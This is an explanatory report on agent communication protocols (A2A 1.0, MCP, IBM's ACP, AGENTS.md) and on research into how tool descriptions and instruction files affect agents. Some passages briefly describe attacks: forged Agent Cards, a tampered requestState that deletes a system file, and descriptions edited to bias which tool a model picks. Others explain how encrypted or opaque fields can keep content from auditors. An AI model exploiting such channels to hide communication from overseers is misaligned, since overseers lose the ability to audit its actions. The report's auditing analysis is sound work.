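The artifact gives the price once as a sentence and once as data, and A2A doesn't require the two to match. If the price were €1,100 in the sentence and 1,000 in the data, the artifact would still be valid, and a manager who relied on the sentence might approve a different sum from the one the shop's ordering software used. The artifact also doesn't show how BrightSupply arrived at its price, since A2A lets agents keep their internal workings private.

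### What version 1.0 changed

The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. According to Ghumare, almost every guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong about individual fields.

A single file written in Protocol Buffers now defines all of A2A's data types. Besides its compact binary encoding, Protocol Buffers has a standard JSON form called ProtoJSON. Software can produce both forms from one definition, so a message has the same structure in each. This also changed the JSON. Here is a PDF as a part in version 0.3 and then in version 1.0:

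```json
{"kind": "file", "file": {"name": "terms.pdf", "mimeType": "application/pdf", "fileWithBytes": "JVBERi0x..."}}
{"raw": "JVBERi0x...", "filename": "terms.pdf", "mediaType": "application/pdf"}
```

The `kind` label is gone, and software now identifies a file part by the presence of `raw`. State names also changed, for example from `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. A person can follow either form, but software written for one may fail to parse the other.

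Version 1.0 specifies three bindings and requires an agent that offers more than one to provide the same functions through each. To check on the quote, an HTTP+JSON client requests `GET /tasks/task-881`. A JSON-RPC client sends the method `GetTask` in a JSON envelope like MCP's. A gRPC client calls a function also named `GetTask`, but its message is in the binary encoding, which replaces field names with numbers. Anyone with access to the unencrypted traffic can decode such messages with the public definition file. Even without the file, ordinary text such as "Yes, dimmable." would be visible among the other bytes.

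Clients and servers also need to agree on a version of A2A. The client puts the version in the `A2A-Version` header of each request, and the server must follow that version's rules or return an error. If the header is missing, the server treats the request as version 0.3. BrightSupply can serve older clients by listing a second interface for version 0.3 on its card.

Both versions are likely to remain in use for a while because the official software libraries were updated at different times. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, reports that the JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* explains that the Java library went through six months of pre-releases.

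### Signed Agent Cards

An attacker who altered BrightSupply's card could send the shop's orders to a different address. Version 1.0 therefore defines how a supplier can sign its card and how a client can check the signature.

A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but the same JSON can have its fields in any order and any amount of space between them. The supplier's software first removes the `signatures` field and certain default values. It then puts the remaining fields in alphabetical order and strips unnecessary spaces. A fragment with only a name and a description would become:

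```json
{"description":"Quotes and orders for lighting products","name":"BrightSupply Sales Agent"}
```

The software uses a private key that only the supplier has to sign this text, together with a short header that identifies the key and the signing method. It adds the signature to the card under `signatures`. The client repeats the clean-up on the card it received and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the name, an address or a skill since the supplier signed the card.

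The protection depends on where the client gets the public key. The signature's header can include a web address for the key, so an attacker who replaces the card could sign the new one with their own key and link to it. A client can guard against this by keeping a list of trusted keys or by accepting keys only from addresses it already trusts. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends that clients check signatures but doesn't require it.

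A valid signature shows who published the card, but BrightSupply could still sign a card that exaggerates what its agent can do. The signature also doesn't cover the messages that follow, which rely on the same encryption and access controls as ordinary web traffic.

### IBM's ACP and its merger into A2A

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol handled the same kind of request through a REST interface, in which clients use standard web methods on addresses that represent things such as agents and jobs. ACP called a job a run. StoreBuyer could have started one by posting this to `/runs`:

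```json
{
  "agent_name": "brightsupply_sales",
  "input": [
    {
      "role": "user",
      "parts": [{"content_type": "text/plain", "content": "Please quote for 400 LED bulbs."}]
    }
  ],
  "mode": "async"
}
```

In `async` mode, the server immediately returned an identifier for the run, which the client used to check progress and collect the result later. A run could also pause to wait for more information. Every part had the same structure, and its `content_type` gave the MIME type. An image would have used the same fields as the text above, with the type `image/png`.

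ACP also supported offline discovery. Developers could include an agent's description in its distribution package, so a catalogue could list the agent even when it wasn't running. This suited companies that start an agent only when a request arrives.

When Blair of IBM and Segal of Google announced the merger in August 2025, they said the ACP team would wind down its own development and contribute its technology and expertise to A2A. Particular A2A features are harder to trace to ACP. The HTTP+JSON binding resembles ACP's REST interface, but A2A seems to have had it about a month before the announcement. Ghumare dates A2A 0.3 to 30 July 2025, and the sample card in his guide lists HTTP+JSON for that version.

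A2A may also have borrowed the way it structures message parts from ACP. Google's 2025 A2A specification had separate types for text, files and data, while version 1.0 has a single type with an optional media type, much as ACP did. But the A2A specification's explanation for removing the old type labels cites Protocol Buffers and simpler code, and doesn't mention ACP. Version 1.0 doesn't list packaged descriptions as a way to find an agent, though a registry can hold an agent's card while the agent is switched off.

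The merger had no effect on the Agent Client Protocol or the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which share only their initials with IBM's ACP.

### Would MCP have done the same job?

Google's launch announcement and the A2A specification both describe A2A as a complement to MCP. While preparing the quote, BrightSupply's agent could look up its stock through MCP without StoreBuyer seeing those calls. The specification distinguishes the two protocols by purpose and gives no measurements of speed, cost or success.

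The boundary is less clear for a job this simple. BrightSupply could offer an MCP tool named `request_quote` instead of an agent. If the A2A client waits for each answer, as it does by default, each protocol needs three requests: one for the card or the list of tools, one for the quote, and one to answer the question about dimmable bulbs. The protocols differ more in what those requests contain.

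| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What the client asks for | A named tool | A job that the message describes |
| Published rules for the input | A schema for each tool | Accepted media types |
| How the client answers a question | It repeats the original call and adds the answer | It sends a new message with the task's identifier |
| Where the unfinished job is kept | In a string that the client returns, or on the server | On the server |
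| Support for work that takes hours | An optional extension | Part of the core protocol |

A2A suits a request whose details aren't settled yet, because StoreBuyer can describe what it wants without fitting it to a schema. MCP leaves a clearer record of each step. The second MCP call would contain the product, the quantity and the answer about dimming, so a person could understand it without the first. To understand "Yes, dimmable." in the A2A log, a person would need BrightSupply's question, and BrightSupply's server may not have kept that question.

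## How do plain-language descriptions tell agents what tools, agents and projects do?

An MCP tool's input schema specifies only the form of its arguments. The model can't see the code behind the tool, so the rest of its information comes from the tool's name and the developer's written description. A2A clients and coding agents also depend on such text.

### A tool, a skill and a project file

Suppose an online shop lets AI agents handle refunds. Its developers offer the refund function as an MCP tool:

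```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer whose order did not arrive",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

Software can use the schema to reject a call that lacks an order number, or one with an amount of zero or "forty-eight". It can't use the schema to check whether the order failed to arrive, because that condition appears only in the description. Neither the schema nor the description gives the unit of `amount`.

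The shop also runs a support agent that other companies' agents can reach through A2A. Its Agent Card lists this skill:

```json
{
  "id": "refunds",
  "name": "Refunds",
  "description": "Refunds orders that did not arrive. Cannot exchange goods.",
  "tags": ["refund", "payment", "missing order"],
  "examples": ["Order A-1001 never arrived. Please refund it."],
  "inputModes": ["text/plain"]
}
```

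A2A has no fixed list of tags, so developers choose their own. A registry that matches exact words would find this skill in a search for "refund" but miss it in a search for "money back". The `examples` field gives typical requests, but real requests don't have to resemble them. If a client asks for an exchange anyway, the shop's agent has to understand the request and decline it.

The code for the refund service has its own AGENTS.md file:

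```markdown
# Refund service

- Store every amount as a whole number of US cents.
- Run `pytest tests/refunds` after each change. The full test suite takes 20 minutes.
- Never call the live payment service from a test.
```

AGENTS.md has no required fields, so any text is valid. The coding agent's software puts the file into the context window, and the model treats the text as instructions.

| | What software can check | What only the text conveys |
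|---|---|---|
| MCP tool | Whether a call has the required arguments, with the right types and permitted values | What the tool does, when to use it and what each argument means |
| A2A skill | Whether the card has its required fields and a message has an accepted media type | Which jobs the agent takes, and its limits |
| AGENTS.md | Nothing, unless developers write separate checks | All of the instructions |

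### The 4,800-dollar refund

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP and AGENTS.md, held a conference in Tokyo in September 2026. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Angie Jones, the foundation's vice-president for developer experience, described a hypothetical support agent that refunds a customer whose order never arrived. The order record correctly gives the amount as 4,800 cents, but the model leaves out the unit when it calls the refund tool. The tool treats the number as dollars, so the customer receives $4,800 instead of $48.

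With the shop's tool, the faulty call would look like this:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1001", "amount": 4800}}
```

The call is valid because 4,800 is a number above zero. Someone reading it in a log could easily miss the mistake, since the message looks clear and nothing in it shows that a unit is missing.

The developers could add a description to the argument, such as "Amount in US dollars, for example 48.00". A model that reads this has a reason to convert the cents. But if it copies 4,800 anyway, the software still accepts the call. To catch the mistake in Jones's case, the schema has to make the unit an argument of its own:

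```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
    "unit": {"enum": ["cents", "dollars"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "unit"]
}
```

Now a call without a unit fails. The server can explain the error, and the model can try again with `"unit": "cents"`. The model could still wrongly choose "dollars", but the log would then show the wrong unit, and a reviewer could check it against the order.

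Other changes would also have prevented the overpayment, each with its own weakness:

| Change to the tool | Effect on a call with a bare 4,800 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Describe `amount` as US dollars | The tool pays $4,800 unless the model converts the amount first | The model may overlook the description |
| Replace `amount` with `amount_cents` | The tool pays $48 | A model that converts to dollars first would refund 48 cents |
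| Require a `unit` | Software rejects the call | The model may supply the wrong unit |
| Set a maximum of 500 dollars | Software rejects the call | The customer could get $400 for an order worth 400 cents |
| Remove `amount` and look up the order's total | The model has no amount to enter | Partial refunds need a separate tool |

The server could also compare each refund with the order's total before paying. JSON Schema can't make this comparison because the total is in the shop's database, not in the message.

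Jones asked the audience whether the team, the software that ran the agent, the model, or the tools and data were to blame. Most people chose the team. She replied that the model had made the mistake, but that people were responsible for building a system that kept such mistakes out of live use. Her example is invented, so it doesn't show how often models drop units.

### Formal meanings in the 1990s

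Researchers in the 1990s tried to build more of the meaning into the messages themselves. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, describe the two best-known results, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA-ACL). Both give every message a performative, a type such as "ask", "inform" or "request" that states what the sender is doing by sending it. In FIPA-ACL, the shop's support agent might request a refund like this:

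```text
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name support)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name payments))
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology shop-payments
  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name payments)
             (refund :order A-1001
                     :amount (money :value 48 :currency USD))))")
```

FIPA defined its performatives in a logic of belief and intention. If agent *i* informs agent *j* that a statement φ is true, the definition is:

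```text
Precondition:     B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
Intended effect:  B_j φ
```

`B_i φ` means that *i* believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that *j* already believes either φ or its opposite, and `Uif_j φ` means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. An agent may therefore inform another of something only if it believes the statement and doesn't think the other agent already has a view on it. The aim is for the other agent to believe it too.

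The definition makes sincerity part of the meaning of `inform`, so every correct use of it is faithful in this report's sense. But a program that monitors the messages can't inspect the sender's beliefs. It can check that a message begins with `inform` and has the right structure, but an insincere agent can send an identical message.

The `:ontology` line is more useful for the refund. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines a subject's terms and how they relate. If the `shop-payments` ontology defines money as a value with a currency, software can reject an amount without one. But both agents must use the same ontology, so if the shop starts offering store credit, someone has to add the term and every partner has to update its software. Yuan and colleagues say these languages didn't spread widely because their hand-built ontologies were hard to maintain, too rigid for open-ended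 settings and difficult to connect to web services.

A developer can add a store-credit tool by describing it in one plain-language sentence, and an agent that has never encountered the shop can use it the same day. Staff who know nothing about formal logic can read the description too. In exchange, developers gave up the ability to use a program to check that both sides mean the same thing. Two models may interpret "Refund a customer" differently, and a single model's interpretation may change after an update.

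JSON Schema fills part of the gap. The required `unit` field makes the unit explicit for one tool, whereas a shared ontology would have done so for every shop that adopted it. Another shop may call the same field `currency` or leave it out, and a model has to handle each version.

### What 18 current protocols leave to the text

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols by dividing communication into three layers. The communication layer gets a message from one agent to another, the syntactic layer gives it a form that both can parse, and the semantic layer helps them agree on what it means. The researchers judged each protocol on three features per layer, mainly from its official specification. This table shows their scores for the three protocols covered in the previous sections:

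| Layer | Feature | MCP | A2A | IBM's ACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Transport | Full | Full | Full |
| | Streaming | Full | Full | Full |
| | Security | Partial | Full | Full |
| Syntactic | Schemas | Full | Full | Full |
| | Lifecycle | Partial | Full | Full |
| | Error handling | Full | Full | Partial |
| Semantic | Clarification | Little or none | Full | Little or none |
| | Shared context | Little or none | Full | Partial |
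| | Verification | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |

Most of the 18 protocols define how to deliver and structure messages, but few have built-in ways to settle an ambiguity or check an interpretation. Yuan and colleagues say a semantic layer should verify details such as units, ranges, identities and times. When a protocol has no such checks, developers add their own in prompts and connecting code. The researchers regard this as a hidden burden, because each team solves the problem separately and must maintain its solution.

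Their score for MCP on clarification seems harsh. An MCP server can put a question to the user in the middle of a call, as the hotel server did about its non-refundable rate. But the question goes to the user rather than the calling model, and MCP can't make a server detect that a request is ambiguous. A2A can't make an agent detect ambiguity either, despite its full score. The researchers' example is "Book a flight to Springfield", which could mean the city in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts. An A2A agent can pause the task and ask which one, but only if its model detects the ambiguity. Otherwise it books one of the two flights, and its A2A messages are still correct.

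### Defects in MCP tool descriptions

If models depend on descriptions, their quality should affect how well agents work. Two large studies in 2026 found many defects in the descriptions, but they measured different consequences.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers. From Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources, they compiled six elements of a good description: the tool's purpose, when and how to use it, its limitations, an explanation of its inputs, enough detail, and examples. Language models scored each element from 1 to 5. A score below 3 counted as a "smell", a term software engineers use for a weakness that may cause trouble later. At least one smell appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Servers from volunteers and servers from companies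 such as GitHub and PayPal both had these problems.

The 97.1% figure reflects a demanding standard. A description needs at least three or four sentences to count as detailed enough, so CityWeather's "Get the current weather in a city" would probably have several smells, even though it makes the tool's function clear enough for most people and models. The 56% figure is more worrying because it concerns the most basic thing a description has to convey.

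The researchers then had models rewrite the descriptions to include all six elements, and tested agents on MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in areas such as finance and managing code. Task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67.46% more steps, and results got worse in 16.67% of cases. Shorter rewrites with only some of the elements often did as well as the full ones. Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that a missing example is a minor defect.

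One of the paper's examples closely resembles the refund. The description of a tool for historical share prices called for either a period or "start and end", but didn't name the date arguments or give their format. When asked about a single month, a model would use the period instead and fetch several years of prices. When the arguments were named `start_date` and `end_date`, in the form yyyy-mm-dd, models requested only the dates needed.

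Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with the underlying code on 10,831 servers, using a language model to find the differences. They sorted the defects into 18 types. The most common were:

| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name repeated elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for an argument | 3,449 |
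| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| No statement of when to use the tool | 2,972 |

Repeated tool names, such as `read_file`, cause trouble mainly when an application connects to several servers that use the same name. Describing an argument incorrectly causes trouble even with a single server. If the shop's description gave `amount` in dollars while the code expected cents, a model that followed the description would refund the wrong sum every time.

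To test the effect on models, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers, with equivalent functions within each group. They rewrote the description of one server per group and gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 requests for each group. The model picked the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. It did so more often for brief requests such as "Read file" (78%) than for detailed ones (68%).

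All five servers could do the job, so the experiment shows that wording changes which server a model chooses, but not that the choice leads to better work. The earlier paper *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that editing a tool's description could greatly increase how often models used it. This gives developers a motive to exaggerate.

Neither study counted real losses like the one in Jones's case. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) came closer in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* by starting from reported problems. They collected 3,282 bug reports from 279 software projects and found that 407 concerned MCP. But they studied only faults in the servers' own code, so they would not have counted a model dropping a unit, even if a stricter schema would have prevented the error.

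These results give developers a practical reason to write clear descriptions, even if no one plans to audit the traffic. Text that helps a model usually helps a person too, but not always. Wang and colleagues considered including readability in their quality standard but left it out because they judged that it matters more to humans than to language models. A description could meet their standard and still be hard for a person to follow.

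### Do AGENTS.md files help coding agents?

An MCP description is often the model's only source of information about a tool. But a coding agent can look for a project's rules in the code, tests and README file, so an AGENTS.md file may repeat what the agent would find anyway.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark whose projects had none. Each agent attempted every task without an instruction file and with a model-generated one, and attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' file as well. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

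| Instruction file | Average change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by a model, 138 new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, 138 new tasks | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents did act on the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a program for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Overviews of the code, which many files include, didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

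*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents with a file produced about 20% fewer output tokens on average and finished about 20% sooner. The token reduction came mostly from a small number of runs with very high token use, while the time reduction was more widespread. The two studies differ in their agents, tasks and measures of resource use, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

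In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) looked for an explanation by running Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on tasks from three projects. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three conditions: without instructions, with the full AGENTS.md text in its prompt, and with files it could look up. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without instructions and 56% with the full text, while Codex passed 59% and 57%, respectively.

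With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculated that it would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and would need 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point one. His examination of near-misses may be more informative. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. The instruction file contained no fact that would have corrected this choice.

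One fact that did seem to matter was a warning, in the instructions for a project called opshin, that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the full instructions in the prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and its average working time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri found this pattern after the main analysis, on only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar saving. But it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents follow specific instructions, and their advice to include only what the project doesn't already document.

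Test results also capture only part of what these files are for. A team may write "Single quotes, no semicolons" to keep its code consistent, and an agent that ignores the rule can still pass every test. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes ContextCov, a tool that turns AGENTS.md rules into checks outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when ContextCov enforced them, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The shop could apply this approach by blocking the payment service's address on the test machine as well as telling agents not to use it.

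Agents can also follow a file too closely. The same paper cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. If the shop began storing amounts in dollars but left the line about cents in AGENTS.md, the file would cause the error it was meant to prevent. A reader could understand the instruction without knowing it was wrong.

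### Skills delivered over MCP

Longer instructions take up space in the context window, so some systems load them only when an agent needs them. In Anthropic's Agent Skills, for example, a skill is a folder of instructions that can also contain scripts and reference material. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent starts with only the skill's name and a short description, then loads the full instructions if it decides the skill fits the task. The skills on an A2A Agent Card are different. They describe what another agent can do but don't include instructions for the client to do it.

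MCP's ordinary resource requests are enough to deliver such a package. The shop's server could list its refund instructions as a resource:

```json
{
  "uri": "shop://skills/refunds.md",
  "name": "refund-instructions",
  "description": "How to refund an order that did not arrive. Read before using issue_refund.",
  "mimeType": "text/markdown"
}
```

The host could show the model this entry and fetch the file with `resources/read` when the model requests it. The file might say that order records use cents, that `issue_refund` takes amounts in dollars, and that a manager must approve any refund above $200. The shop could update the instructions for every connected agent by changing one file. JSON Schema would still check only the call to `issue_refund`, so an agent that skipped or misread the file could make the same mistake.

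The short description largely determines whether the agent reads the file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Delivering the file over MCP would at least make the omission visible, because a fetch from the shop's server appears in the log as a `resources/read` request, while loading a skill from the agent's own disk leaves no trace in MCP traffic. An auditor who finds a refund with no such request before it has a reason to check whether the agent had the instructions, although the host may have stored a copy from an earlier task.

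## Do the specifications require messages to be readable?

MCP requires every message to be decodable. A2A's three standard bindings in effect require this too, but an A2A agent can also use a custom binding with its own encoding. Neither protocol requires a message's content to be understandable, except for a few labels and descriptions that developers are supposed to write for people.

Both specifications use "MUST" for an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" for a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, and "MAY" for an option. Most of the rules that would help a human reader are recommendations. For example, under the Model Context Protocol, clients SHOULD log tool use for audit purposes, so a client that keeps no log can still comply.

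### The rules for each part of a message

The table covers two of the three senses of "readable". It leaves out faithfulness, because software that checks a message's format can't detect whether the message reflects what drives the agent's behavior.

| Part of the message | Must it be decodable? | Must a person be able to understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP method names, such as `tools/call` | Yes | The specification explains its own methods |
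| MCP tool names | Yes | No |
| MCP titles | Yes | They are meant for people, but are optional |
| MCP tool descriptions | Yes | MCP calls them human-readable but sets no test |
| A2A skill descriptions | Yes | A2A sets no vocabulary or test |
| Text in either protocol | Yes | No |
| Structured data | Yes | No |
| Images, sound and other files | Only as bytes, which need a suitable program | No |
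| Links to files | The address, but not the file | No |
| MCP error messages | Yes | MCP recommends one concise sentence |
| Metadata | Yes | Only the fields that a specification defines have a public meaning |
| MCP's `requestState` | The string, but not necessarily its contents | No, and clients must not interpret it |
| MCP extensions | Yes, since they use MCP messages | It depends on the extension |
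| MCP custom transports | Yes, they must keep the JSON-RPC format | No |
| A2A custom bindings | It depends on the binding | No |

MCP recommends that tool names have at most 128 characters and use only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Both `get_weather` and `q7_vex` meet that standard. The rule for titles comes closest to requiring understandable text. The *mcp types* page for the official Python library describes a title as "optimized to be human-readable and easily understood". Descriptions are partly for the model, and the November 2025 MCP schema presents a resource's description as a hint that can improve the model's understanding.

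The rules for structured data became looser in July 2026. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol, `structuredContent` can now hold any JSON value. Before that it had to be an object, in which every value has a name. A tool with no output schema can therefore return this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "[0.113, -0.482, 0.097]"}],
  "structuredContent": [0.113, -0.482, 0.097]
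}
```

The text copy doesn't help a person, because it repeats the same unexplained numbers. Only the optional output schema could explain them.

Agents have even more freedom when they send files. An A2A `raw` part can contain any bytes, and its media type may be as vague as `application/octet-stream`, the general label for binary data. The bytes could be a photograph, a compressed archive or numbers from inside a model.

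The specifications leave metadata just as open. MCP has rules for naming `_meta` fields. A company called Example would begin its field names with `com.example/`, but the company decides what the values mean. A2A has a `tenant` field for servers that handle several customers. Ghumare describes the field as an opaque string with no defined format.

### Extensions and custom bindings

Two developers who want a more compact format can define an MCP extension. Their clients and servers would announce it in a field like this:

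```json
{"extensions": {"com.example/compact": {"codebook": "v4"}}}
```

Here `codebook` might refer to a private list of abbreviations. If only one side supports an extension, the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) requires that side to return to ordinary MCP or reject the request. The private format could therefore spread only among developers who chose it, and a server would still need to support the ordinary format to serve other customers. Nobody at MCP would have to approve later changes to the abbreviations. Even for official extensions, MCP leaves updates to each extension's maintainers.

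The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter than A2A about message format. Developers may build a custom transport for MCP, but it must preserve the JSON-RPC message format. A2A version 0.2.1, which Google published in 2025, required JSON-RPC over HTTP, but version 0.3 made JSON-RPC one of several options, including gRPC, which uses a binary encoding. A2A's current documentation on *custom protocol bindings* explains how an agent can use other channels, such as MQTT, a messaging system for small devices with poor connections. The agent lists the binding on its Agent Card under a web address that identifies the binding.

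AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM*, an experimental binding, describes how to send A2A messages in Protocol Buffers with end-to-end encryption, which limits who can read them. Ordinary web encryption protects each connection separately, so a gateway can read a message it receives on one connection before forwarding it on another. With end-to-end encryption, the gateway can still forward the message but can't read it unless it has the keys. Even if the agents write to each other in plain English, a company logging traffic at the gateway without the keys would have only encrypted bytes unless one of the agents saved a readable copy.

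### The `requestState` field

An MCP server that needs an answer from the user can attach a `requestState` string to its question, and the client returns the string with the answer. The May 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol has an example in which the server asks "Delete 3 files?" and attaches this:

```text
eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=
```

This is Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters by regrouping their 24 bits into sixes. The first four characters, `eyJz`, come from `{"s`:

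```text
Characters   {          "          s
Bytes        01111011   00100010   01110011
Regrouped    011110   110010   001001   110011
As numbers   30       50       9        51
Base64       e        y        J        z
```

The number 30 stands for `e` because Base64 counts the capital letters from 0 to 25 and then the small letters from 26. The whole string decodes to:

```json
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
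```

Anyone with the log can do this without a password or key. But the Model Context Protocol lets servers use any format for this field, including encrypted tokens and binary data. If the server had encrypted the same 32 characters, the log would contain a similar-looking string that nobody could decode without the server's key.

Security is one reason for developers to encrypt the field. Körbächer describes a malicious client that changes `step` from 1 to 2 and replaces the three files with a system file. The server then skips the confirmation and deletes the wrong file. Servers must guard against such changes, but they can do so while leaving the contents readable to anyone. With a method called HMAC, the server uses a secret key to compute a code from the contents and attaches the code to them. If a client changes the contents, the code no longer matches. Encryption is necessary only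 when the contents are confidential.

The choice can determine what an auditor learns. In the example, the user sees the question "Delete 3 files?", while the names of the files are in `requestState`. If the original call had named only a folder and the server encrypted the state, the log would show that the user agreed to delete three files but not which ones. The server could avoid this by naming the files in the question. Some servers keep the list themselves and send only a reference, such as `{"ref": "pending:7f3a9c21"}`, which is easy to decode but doesn't contain the names.

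The log may also lack the string. Körbächer advises operators to connect the two halves of an exchange with a separate identifier so that they don't have to log `requestState`. A server can also send a `requestState` without a question, for example to postpone work when it is busy, and the client may then retry. In that case, the opaque string is the only new information in the exchange.

However, `requestState` adds little to two agents' ability to communicate privately. Two developers working together could ignore the rule against inspecting it, and the log wouldn't show that they had, but they could just as easily put a private code in an ordinary text field.

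### Why A2A agents are opaque

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls agents "potentially opaque" and aims to let them cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. "Opaque" refers to the agents, not their messages. The messages can be in plain English, like the quote for light bulbs that BrightSupply's agent sent to the shop's agent, StoreBuyer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client gets the other agent's card, a task identifier and the task's states, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

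Companies have good reasons to want this. BrightSupply wouldn't want customers to see what it pays for bulbs or how it instructs its model to negotiate. KodeKloud, a training company, lists intellectual property and privacy as the main benefits. The Lossless Group argues that opacity makes work between organisations manageable, since an agent shows its skills but not the prompts, model or tools behind them. BrightSupply could therefore replace its model without asking customers to change anything. Opacity also helps security, because an attacker who takes over one agent doesn't automatically gain access to its partners' memories.

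But some important information never enters the shared record. Suppose BrightSupply has told its agent to charge more when a shop has no other supplier. The shop's manager could read and understand the whole negotiation in the A2A log and find nothing that revealed this rule. BrightSupply's agent could also pass part of the job to a delivery company's agent without telling StoreBuyer.

BrightSupply can keep its own full records, but an investigator would need access to them. Ghumare points out that a single request can pass from A2A to an agent that calls MCP servers through a gateway, with each layer monitored separately. Shared trace identifiers could link these records if both companies agreed to use them and to open their logs.

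Opacity may also discourage companies from sending each other their models' internal states, which people can't read. A company that wants to keep its agent's memory and reasoning private has a reason not to share those states, although A2A doesn't forbid it.

### What MCP, A2A and ACP cannot express about governance

In their June 2026 paper, Kang and Diponegoro scored the protocols against six requirements for group decisions, which they derived from organisational theory, research on groups of agents and standards for companies. A protocol earned two points for each requirement it fully met and one for each it partly met, for a maximum of 12.

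| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting, removing and assigning roles to agents | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberation: making, challenging and answering arguments | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent: keeping minority views in the final record | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation: passing a decision to a person under set conditions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
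| Audit: a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Points out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the paper's example, five agents decide whether a system's design meets compliance rules. One votes −0.6 on a scale from opposition to support, and its vote stays sealed until everyone has voted. Another agent's objection must appear in the final decision. If the group's average confidence falls below 0.6, the matter goes to a vice-president. Without shared message types, standard software couldn't count the votes or confirm that the final decision included the objection.

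Some of the scores are open to question. A2A's `AUTH_REQUIRED` state lets an agent pause a task to get a person's approval. A2A doesn't define when an agent must do this, but under the paper's scoring, a mechanism without conditions should count as partial. An MCP server can also question the user in the middle of a call, which arguably deserves a point too, though Kang and Diponegoro consider it a request for input rather than a transfer of authority.

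ACP's score looks too high. The paper credits it with formal message types such as "propose", "reject" and "counter". These sound more like the older FIPA-ACL than IBM's ACP, whose messages contain a role and a list of parts. MCP's only point may also be out of date. The paper assessed the November 2025 version and awarded the point partly for sessions, which MCP removed a month later.

These corrections don't affect the findings on voting and dissent, but they suggest that the protocols provide more ways to involve a person than the paper describes.

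### Could extensions or gateways fill the gaps?

Designers of A2A could reply that a core protocol doesn't need voting because anyone can add it. A2A extensions can define new data, methods and task states, and Kang and Diponegoro accept that all six requirements could in theory become extensions. Such a vote might look like this:

```json
{"data": {"claim": "c-041", "round": 1, "position": -0.6}, "mediaType": "application/json"}
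```

Agents can already send this data today. An extension would define `position` as a value from −1 to 1 and require software to keep it sealed until the round ends. The extension would work only if every agent in the group supported it.

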